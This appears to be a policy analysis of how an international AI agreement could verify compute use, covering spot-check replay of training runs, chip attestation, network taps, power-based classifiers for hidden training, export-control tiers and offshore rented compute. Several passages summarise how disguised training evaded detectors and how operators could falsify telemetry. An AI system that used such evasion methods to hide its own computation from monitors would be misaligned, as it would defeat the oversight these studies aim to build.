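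Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features the scheme needs. The inspected state would also control the hardware that stores the logs, which is largely why researchers have since looked for evidence outside the chip.

### Following one declared run

Suppose the entrant's national laboratory declares a permitted run of 10^25 FLOP, on 2,900 H100s for 100 days. The laboratory saves the model's state about every 14 minutes, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. The record of each segment contains the starting weights, the data, the code and the final weights. If each saved state is a terabyte, together they would fill about 500 large hard drives, which cost little compared with 2,900 chips.

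The laboratory would not want to hand these records over, so it gives inspectors a cryptographic hash of each one as the run proceeds. A hash is a short string that a public formula produces from a file, like the digital fingerprints that protected the hard drives copied in Iraq. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If inspectors later ask for segment 4,107, the laboratory has to produce the original record, because an edited version would not match. Until then, inspectors cannot recover the weights from the hash.

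A matching hash shows that the laboratory has not changed the record since committing to it, but somebody has to repeat the computation to check whether the record was true.

Repeating a sample is enough. Inspectors wait until the laboratory has committed to the records, then choose segments at random. If a share p of the segments is false, the chance that k checks miss all of them is

(1 − p)^k

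If 1% of segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments, not the length of the run, so 300 would also be enough for a run ten times as long. Smaller shares need more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

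Whether it is safe to miss 1% depends on what the inspectors are sampling. In this run, 1% is only 10^23 FLOP. But the entrant's whole stock performs about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would falsify only about one record in 6,300 if all records were the same size. Inspectors would need to check around 19,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding a false one.

A trusted computer then loads the starting weights of each chosen segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the recorded final weights. The 300 segments make up 3% of the run, so 290 H100s could repeat them in 30 days.

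Finding a computer that both sides trust is the harder part. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", possibly on neutral ground, alongside narrow-purpose verification devices inside ordinary data centers. Both sides would check the center's hardware and code, and it would run tests without revealing the laboratory's secrets. The proposal is meant to work even if developers can train across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the treaty covers military and intelligence AI. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", which seems fair, since each side would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the building or its chips.

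The last step is compute accounting. If the site has 5,000 chips and the run used 2,900, inspectors still need an explanation for the other 2,100.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" that could supply this evidence. They think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully, but that people could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced much further.

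One layer of verification uses functions built into the chips. It could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips might need replacing, and a state may not trust chips from a rival's supplier. Part of the technology exists as "confidential computing", in which a chip keeps data encrypted and signs a statement about the software it is running (attestation). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already works at a limited scale on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips for low-sensitivity computations, but that very sensitive ones will require serious investment in data center security.

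*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, which is still a proposal. A processor would collect "receipts" for a chip's operations and combine them into a general claim, such as that a job stayed below a FLOP limit. The details would never leave the device. The paper lists open problems, including how to ensure that supposed training data do not introduce undeclared computation.

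Two layers use external devices, which engineers could add to existing data centers. Network taps record the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors measure physical effects such as power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a tap on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes, and the operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that it carries nothing else. The device would also standardize parts of the traffic that could otherwise carry hidden messages. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. According to the paper, a small team could probably build a demonstration device in a few months. Such a tap would make it hard to get the finished model from a forbidden training run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the run.

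The remaining three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, personnel-based checks that could also expose hidden sites. Whistleblower programs could start soonest.

Extra layers, like repeated searches for a closed program, help most when they fail for different reasons. But taps and sensors may both depend on the same trusted computer for analysis, and every comparison with a site's capacity depends on the chip inventory. An error in that computer or the inventory could weaken several layers at once.

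### Can a meter recognize training?

Training leaves physical traces because it involves two steps that inference, the use of a finished model, skips. After the model processes some text, the training software works backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. It then updates the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs in a machine, and trained a classifier to detect ML training. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, without measurably slowing the chips. They then disguised training using 20 families of methods over five rounds, retraining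 the classifier after each round. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, where communication between chips provides more clues. It caught 43 to 87% of the hardest single-GPU disguises when it had not been trained on them.

Those figures assume the readings are genuine. A state that controls the chip's software could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs hardware that protects the readings, signs them, and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

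An inspector's own sensor avoids much of that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. When training was disguised in four different ways, the classifier detected it at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected training 48 to 88% of the time, and an extra rule for recognizing when training updates the weights raised this to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69%.

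Putting a probe on each of 500,000 chips would be a lot of work, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter at the edge of a data center could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers' software tracks this rhythm even when it gradually speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window.

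A rate of 1% would still produce about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 such windows. Combining a whole day's readings reduced the rate to 0.1% per run, and the software still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best of eight disguises. In small-scale tests, that disguise forced the operator to use 93 to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. The results are encouraging, but the data center's power traces were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

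### Power as a measure of total use

Recognizing that training is happening is easier than measuring how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the use of energy readings for this measurement on Nvidia A100s. Inspectors subtract the energy the declared work should have used from the metered total. But operations in the same number format used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Inspectors therefore have to allow for the declared work having used the higher amount. If it used less, the difference could have powered hidden operations, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

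The paper's bound on hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = declared share × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − declared share) × 2

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about an idle chip's power use, and the 2 is there because hidden work in a simpler number format could run twice as fast. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of capacity and both limits equal about 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. This bound is cautious, because a cheat may be unable to reach all the extremes at once. In a test of cheating, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

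Repeating the declared work on a trusted computer would lower the bound to 34%, but only if inspectors also knew the chip's clock speed, which they have no deployable way to determine yet. If they don't know the clock speed, the bound stays near 100%. With every further restriction the researchers considered, including assumptions about what kind of work a cheat would hide, the bound falls to 5.9%.

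The imagined entrant's chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations in a year at peak speed, and even 5.9% of that is nearly enough for a run of 10^27 operations. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound from one chip to a whole site. Still, a power meter seems much better suited to alerting inspectors to possible training than to accounting for a year's total computation.

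### Repeating a computation exactly

Re-running a computation can give a different result even when no one has cheated, because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order may depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that in a language model, a tiny error may change one token (a word or part of a word), after which the rest of the answer can be completely different.

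*DiFR* (2025) checks each token against the prediction of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. It detected when a provider had secretly used cruder 4-bit arithmetic to save money, within 300 tokens and at no extra cost to the provider. Its AUC was above 0.999, which means the test would rank a randomly chosen degraded sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time.

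*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's outputs down to the last bit on four types of Nvidia chip, once conditions including the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests in a batch were fixed. An operator that reports these conditions can no longer blame a mismatch on numerical noise. Exact prediction also helps protect secrets, because an operator could otherwise use variation that looks like noise to send information out of a data center.

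Some replay methods compare a model's internal calculations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that these methods let inspectors confirm that a text is consistent with the model, but not that the text was sampled from it in the normal way.

The table covers tests that researchers have run, while Shavit's scheme, the network tap, the receipt-collecting processor and the jointly verified data center are proposals.

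| Test | Hardware and scale | Main result | False alarms | Cost to an honest operator | Adversary tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, built-in readings | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% | No measurable slowdown | Yes; 43–87% caught in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Part of the 3% overall error | A probe on the power cables | Yes; 48–88% caught in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
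| Kimpson and colleagues, site meter | Simulated data center | At least 96% of training found | 1% per five minutes | A meter outside the chips | Yes, in simulation; at least 87% caught over a day |
| Kimpson and colleagues, total energy | Individual A100s | Hidden work of up to 116% of capacity not excluded | None by design, since the test allows for the costliest honest work | A power meter | Yes; hid 41% of capacity |
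| *DiFR*, token checks | Up to 300 tokens per check | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit arithmetic | Reflected in the AUC | None | Cheaper arithmetic and simulated bugs |
| *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* | L40, L40S, A100 and H100 | Exact match | None if the reported conditions are right | No loss of performance | The design assumes one |

The last two rows concern inference, but the entrant's declared run is training. When the trusted computer repeats a segment of training, the same rounding problem occurs over many consecutive steps, so the computer must either reproduce the original conditions or allow some difference in the final weights. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is an open problem. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of low-trust AI computing suggests verifying inference first and auditing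 finished models until training verification is ready. A project could do that, but auditing a finished model would not show how much computation went into it.

### When training resembles inference

All the classifiers depend on training and inference leaving different traces, but reinforcement learning makes the difference less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer updates the weights to favor the better ones. Making the attempts is inference and can take up most of the computation, so a declared reinforcement learning run may look like inference for much of the day even if the laboratory is not trying to disguise it. Such a run is also harder to repeat, because the attempts may depend on outside software or websites, whose responses the laboratory would also have to record.

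*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become an unreliable basis for rules as models gain more from computation during use and from small amounts of further training. If so, inspectors could classify every workload correctly and still miss a dangerous one.

Physical limits on communication might work better than classification for sites that only serve finished models. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips normally exchange during training, so the groups couldn't train one model together in the usual way. Distributed training methods that need less communication would weaken this limit.

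### What the sensors reveal about the model

The measurements that help inspectors could also help spies. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals, and reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of some language models. An entrant would therefore have good reason to object to a foreign probe on every chip.

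Recording less might solve part of this. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier did only slightly worse using one in every 256. Inspectors could install sensors that physically cannot record faster than that reduced rate, and the entrant could take a few apart to check. The slower signal would still need to be tested for what else it reveals before anyone treated it as harmless. The built-in readings are slower still and contain no weights or data, but they are the easiest for the operator to falsify.

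Repeating a computation exposes much more, because the trusted computer needs the actual weights, code and data. The laboratory might accept this for a weather model and refuse it for a model that its country's intelligence service uses. But if the laboratory can refuse for any workload it calls sensitive, it would probably call a forbidden run sensitive too.

### From eight chips to 500,000

The largest machine in the hardware tests that report their scale had eight GPUs. The entrant has the equivalent of 62,500 such machines. If all of them were doing permitted work other than training, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier checked each one once, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 1,900 of them. Inspectors could set a stricter threshold for alarms, but they would then miss more training. They could also wait for repeated alarms, though this helps less if the same unusual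 but permitted workload triggers the alarm every time.

In these experiments, the researchers played the adversary, with limited time and money. A state could employ hundreds of engineers, alter the chips' software, perhaps design its own chips, and practice on a copy of the inspectors' equipment. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, the attackers knew how the classifier worked, and some of their disguises escaped it up to 94% of the time. After retraining on those disguises, the classifier caught all of them. The researchers conclude that the defender has the advantage. That may be true of a long contest, but a state might need to succeed only once, and inspectors cannot retrain the classifier on an attack they never noticed. A state would also pick the disguise that works best, so the lowest detection rate matters more than the average.

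The extra computation needed to hide a training run is a more lasting obstacle, though the entrant has enough chips to hide smaller runs. Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding a run takes 93 to 267% more computation. At that rate, a disguised 10^26 run would need between about 56,000 and 106,000 H100s for 100 days, up from 29,000. A disguised 10^27 run would need 560,000 to more than a million for the same period, so the entrant would have to devote its entire stock to it for roughly four to seven months. These estimates assume that the overhead measured in small-scale training also holds for frontier models, where it could be higher or lower.

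A larger test could settle some of these questions before any state applies to join. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat a system. A founding member could offer one of its commercial data centers, install the meters and taps, and pay engineers from several countries to hide a training run there. The inspectors would not know whether or when a run was happening. Even if the engineers failed for a year, a determined government might still succeed, but an entrant would learn much more about the equipment from this test than from one on eight chips.

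## Chip-export rules as a working example of conditional access

Workload tests are still experimental, but the United States, a likely founding member of a joint AGI project, already lets other countries buy advanced AI chips in return for security promises. It sets the conditions and can change them. This is the closest arrangement in force to the project's entry terms, but the differences are large. The United States decides alone, and the recipient pays for the chips, gets no vote and does not have to close its national AI program. The chip rules are therefore evidence about conditional access, but not about whether a state would accept the duties of membership.

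### The tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The most systematic attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office in January 2025. The rule required companies to get a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025).

Buyers in eighteen allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally get chips without a license. BIS chose countries whose governments had measures to prevent chip diversion, and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers in these countries had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to companies based outside the group or rent those companies enough computing to train a frontier model. Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under an American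 arms embargo, or in Macau, could expect BIS to refuse their license applications. Buyers in all other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could buy chips up to a limit.

The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a score for chip capacity. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts the standard limit, 790 million TPP, to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The table uses the same conversion for each way a capped country could obtain chips.

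| Route | What BIS required | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | A certificate that the buyer was within the limit | 1,700 chips per buyer each year |
| Ordinary licenses | A purchase order and a license application | 50,000 per country through 2027 |
| Ordinary licenses after a government assurance | A commitment by the government to protect the chips | Up to 100,000 per country through 2027 |
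| Approved national operator | A review by several agencies, and security duties | 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |

BIS could also approve data-center operators from the allied countries to build almost anywhere. Approved operators could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single non-allied country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An operator had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

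A government could therefore gain up to 50,000 extra chips by signing, while approval of a single company could bring 320,000. A capped state that wanted more computing power had less to gain from signing than from helping its companies meet the security standard. The imagined entrant would have had little reason to sign, since the extra allowance was only a tenth of the chips it already owns. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that every capped country had the same standard allowance. This made signing worth far more to a small country than to a large one.

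BIS set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size that it expected the most advanced models to need. A joint project could use the same approach for its lower tiers. But even the standard allowance of 50,000 H100s, working together at the utilization assumed earlier, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. BIS considered models trained with more compute than that dangerous enough to restrict the export of their weights. The cap would have kept a country away from the frontier only if the country's chips stayed scattered among many buyers, or if the frontier moved quickly.

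### Why nobody knows if it would have worked

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Industry and America's partners and allies had protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally remove it until November 2026.

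As evidence, the Diffusion Rule is thus closer to the draft agreements than to a functioning system. It shows what officials with access to intelligence and industry data thought a tiered system needed, but not how many governments would have given assurances or whether BIS would have withdrawn approval from a large operator that broke its promises. Its short life is more informative. Partners resented their ranking, and a new US administration abandoned the rule within four months. A joint project with published tiers could face both problems.

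### What the UAE promised for its chips

Washington then began negotiating with individual countries. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announced a partnership based on "joint commitments" to protect technology. According to a White House statement in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology.

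In return, Reuters' sources said, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times the Diffusion Rule's standard allowance for three years. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* complained that negotiators had raised the figure from 100,000 without demanding more security. Tom's Hardware also reports that later rounds of licenses would depend on the UAE's investments. Such a condition lets an inspector check whether a state has paid, but not who uses the chips.

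In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". American law keeps most information about individual export licenses confidential, so outsiders can do little to check how rigorous the requirements are. The first chips under the UAE agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced it, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

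G42 keeps its chips under a compliance system it developed itself, the Regulated Technology Environment. AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* reports that the system has approval under BIS guidelines. This is a sensible way to use the operator's expertise. But if a joint project let an entrant design its own safeguards, the other members would want to read them and have them tested by people the entrant did not choose.

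In July 2026 BIS went further and moved the UAE into one of its most favorable country groups. Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now import AI chips without a license. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and it considers a company's "compliance capabilities and track record" before approving it.

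G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. By then they must become American companies or apply again. The expiry date is useful because BIS can end the privilege without proving a breach. Becoming American would bring the companies' headquarters under American law and make enforcement much easier. A company can agree to change its nationality, but a state could hardly agree to this for its national laboratory.

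### Agreements that ask less of the buyer's government

The American AI Exports Program offers help to groups of companies selling complete packages of AI technology abroad. According to the International Trade Administration's *AI Exports Program RFI* (2025), a proposal must name its target countries, explain who will own and operate the data centers, and comply with American export controls and rules on end users. These requirements apply to the sellers, so the program might spread good security practice through their contracts, but it provides no evidence that a government will accept limits in order to get AI.

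Pax Silica, the group behind the November declaration on AI supply chains, does involve governments. The United States launched it in December 2025, and the UAE joined the next month. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, ten states reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcement and resolve to set up working groups, with proposed topics including supply-chain security hubs and the security of AI itself. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Until the working groups produce something more specific, it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

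Signing the declaration did not protect Singapore from new restrictions. Four days later, a new BIS rule began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent there. Israel also signed, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### The licensing rules at the end of 2026

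The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's tiers, its control on model weights and the program for approving data centers. It instead requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips going to the UAE also need licenses, unless the transaction involves only approved entities. The rule also restricts data centers that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centers are located. Suppliers must obtain information about how a data center checks its customers. If the data center refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

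Even buyers in China can get some chips without their government making a security commitment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. Its conditions apply to sellers and buyers. They include a cap on the volume of each product, at half of what American customers receive, and a requirement that the buyer keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

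The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main promise | Who checks, and how often | Effect on access so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Security by operators; assurances by some governments | BIS, through applications and purchase orders, with yearly review of the limits | None, because BIS never enforced it |
| UAE agreements | Investment, aligned regulation, protection against diversion | BIS and its officer in the UAE; approval of two companies ends in April 2027 | Wider access in July 2026 |
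| AI Exports Program | Sellers follow American export rules | The US government, when it reviews proposals | Depends on each sale |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation in protecting technology | Working groups, which have yet to set any tests | No change in trade terms |
| China licenses, January 2026 | Buyers screen remote users; sellers respect a volume cap | BIS, case by case | Some chips allowed |
| November 2026 rule | Customer checks and reports | BIS, with monthly reports for exempt recipients | Five countries need new licenses |

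The last row shows the clearest loss of access. BIS judged the risk of diversion in the five countries too high, but it did not accuse their governments of breaking an agreement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS also warned it might respond to states that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

Enforcement against companies is slow and disputed. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose imports exceeded what Nvidia found at its sites, is under investigation for suspected chip diversion. American lawmakers are now examining whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A joint project would also struggle to decide when suspicion justifies cutting off a member, and that member might take part in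 the decision.

### Did the conditions change anyone's conduct?

G42 provides the best evidence that they did. The company had close ties to China, which limited its access to American chips under President Biden. In late 2023 it said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and in early 2024 it sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Both steps were costly and came before the agreements described above. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" anchored the partnership. Despite its name, the agreement binds the two companies, which drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The prospect of American chips and money seems to have persuaded G42 to act before anyone gave it a formal list of conditions.

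Malaysia may be another example. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which is close to the declaration a joint project would want. But Malaysia acted amid American pressure over diversion, and days later the United States imposed a license requirement on the country anyway. Other governments will have less reason to offer disclosure if they conclude that it brings them no benefit.

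The rest of the UAE deal looks more like a bargain that both sides wanted for other reasons. The UAE wanted data centers, while the United States wanted investment and hoped that American suppliers would keep out Huawei and other Chinese companies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) upgraded the UAE in July, its notice began with military cooperation against Iran and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment before praising the country's export controls. A separate announcement (BIS, 2026) mentioned the new license-free access alongside the UAE's renewed promise to make matching investments. The security conditions probably affected where the chips sit and who may use them, but probably not whether the deal happened.

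Comparing the UAE with Singapore supports this reading, though two countries are a small sample. Both signed the Pax Silica declarations, and both are trading hubs where chips might be diverted. The UAE had a bilateral agreement, approved companies and very large investment pledges. It kept license-free access for its approved buyers, while Singapore got a new license requirement. An outside observer cannot tell how much of the difference came from better safeguards and how much from the investment pledges. The evidence would be more convincing if a recipient had broken a security condition, lost its chips, and regained access after fixing the problem.

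### The recipient's side of the bargain

The UAE presents its commitments as an achievement, and its embassy calls the country a "trusted node" in the American-aligned technology system. In March 2026, American officials called their side of the agreement "ironclad" but made it conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The United States would presumably judge whether the UAE had met that condition.

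The terms have also changed quickly. In less than two years, the terms for an Emirati company went from a cap of 50,000 chips for its whole country, to a reported quota of 500,000 a year, to license-free purchases that end in 2027. A data center takes years to build and pay for, so even changes in the buyer's favor make planning difficult.

New conditions can also apply to chips that a buyer already has. Under the November rule, a foreign data center needs new authorization if it starts renting substantial computing to Chinese companies, even on chips it installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS also asserts that an older control always covered some of these rentals, a claim that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. A buyer at least keeps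 physical possession of its chips during such a dispute, whereas an entrant that had sent its chips abroad and relied on a joint project for model access would have much less to bargain with.

Recipients could try to buy chips elsewhere, and the American wish to keep Huawei out of the Gulf suggests that this threat gives them some leverage. But Chinese supply is limited. China's own output in 2026 was probably equivalent to around 250,000 H100s, at most half of the UAE's reported yearly quota, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. Recipients could also try to become less dependent on foreign chips. Sagar Sai, an Indian policy expert quoted in NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, welcomes partnerships like Pax Silica but thinks India's long-term resilience depends on building its own capabilities. A state that followed this advice could accept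 conditions while it needed foreign chips and ignore them once it could make its own. Frequent changes in the terms would give it more reason to develop its own chips quickly.

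## Rented, offshore and proxy compute

A developer can train a model on chips that it doesn't own or that are in another country. Suppose inspectors find all of the imagined entrant's 500,000 H100-equivalents (all figures here are invented). Foreign companies rent 100,000 of them. Most of the others run chatbots, hospital software and similar services, and only 60,000 train new models. Abroad, the entrant's companies own 60,000 more chips, and its national laboratory rents 80,000 from cloud providers. A foreign company also uses 40,000 of its own chips to train a model for the laboratory. This is proxy compute, computing power that benefits a state but is held in another party's name. If all 180,000 chips abroad train models, the entrant trains on 240,000 chips, and a perfect national inventory covers only a quarter of them.

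The chips abroad, working together, could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a little over five months, even though the entrant has smuggled nothing and built no secret site.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that one company may own a data center's building, another may own the chips, and a third may use the computing power, while others handle physical and digital security. Any rule for assigning compute to a state has to specify which of these parties determines the assignment.

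### Three ways to assign the same chip

The project could attribute chips to the state where they are located, the state whose companies own them, or the state that uses or benefits from them. The table shows which state the chips would be attributed to under each rule.

| Case | Chips | By territory | By ownership | By user or beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, serving the entrant | 400,000 | Entrant | Entrant | Entrant |
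| At home, rented to foreign companies | 100,000 | Entrant | Entrant | The customers' states |
| Abroad, owned and used by the entrant's companies | 60,000 | Host state | Entrant | Entrant |
| Abroad, rented by the laboratory | 80,000 | Host state | The provider's state | Entrant |
| Abroad, used by a foreign company to train the laboratory's model | 40,000 | Host state | The foreign company's state | Entrant |
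| **Entrant's total** | | **500,000** | **560,000** | **580,000** |

The totals are fairly close, but they cover different chips. The territorial total includes 100,000 chips that the entrant doesn't use and leaves out 180,000 that it does. The ownership total adds the companies' offshore chips but leaves out all the chips the laboratory rents. The last rule comes closest to measuring the entrant's AI effort, but only because it counts chips by beneficiary as well as by user. The user in the last case is the foreign company, so a rule that counted only by user would miss those 40,000 chips.

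Each chip would count once if every state followed the same rule, but under different rules some chips would count twice and others not at all. Suppose the entrant counts chips by territory and the host state counts them by user. Neither would count the 80,000 rented chips, the entrant because they are abroad and the host because their user is foreign. If the two states swapped rules, both would count them.

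The project should probably keep two separate accounts. A register by territory would list each chip once, so that inspectors know where to look, and an account of use by beneficiary would show whether a state had kept to its training limits. The project should not add the two together. A run with several beneficiaries should count in full against each, because otherwise ten states could share a 10^27 run and each report only 10^26.

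### Companies that train abroad

The best-documented cases involve Chinese companies, because for years the United States did little to stop them from renting advanced chips abroad that they could not buy. These rentals are evidence that training abroad is practical, but not that the companies broke a promise, because most were apparently legal at the time.

The largest is ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. That equals about 82,000 H100s by the American government's performance score, slightly more than the imagined laboratory rents. The cloud company Aolani had already been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani would own and operate the new cluster, worth about $2.5 billion,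 though it then had only about $100 million worth of hardware. It was unclear who was paying for the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. An ownership rule would assign the chips to Aolani, whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

Aolani has since signed letters of intent for much more space. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) puts Aolani's planned capacity in Malaysia at up to 580 megawatts by 2027, more than all of the imagined entrant's domestic chips would draw. The company expects to serve many customers, but the plan shows how much computing a single rental provider might offer.

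ByteDance used more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. The British provider, Nscale, got 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document named only Spring, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. An inspector who read only the customer's name would have attributed the work to Singapore.

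The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly got access to about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, in a deal worth around $100 million. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* reports that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The operator legally owned the chips but would not have bought them without INF Tech.

In a smaller case from 2025, four people flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data to use on 300 rented servers with at most 2,400 GPUs. Such work may therefore depend little on the internet. The rental broke no Malaysian law, according to Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*.

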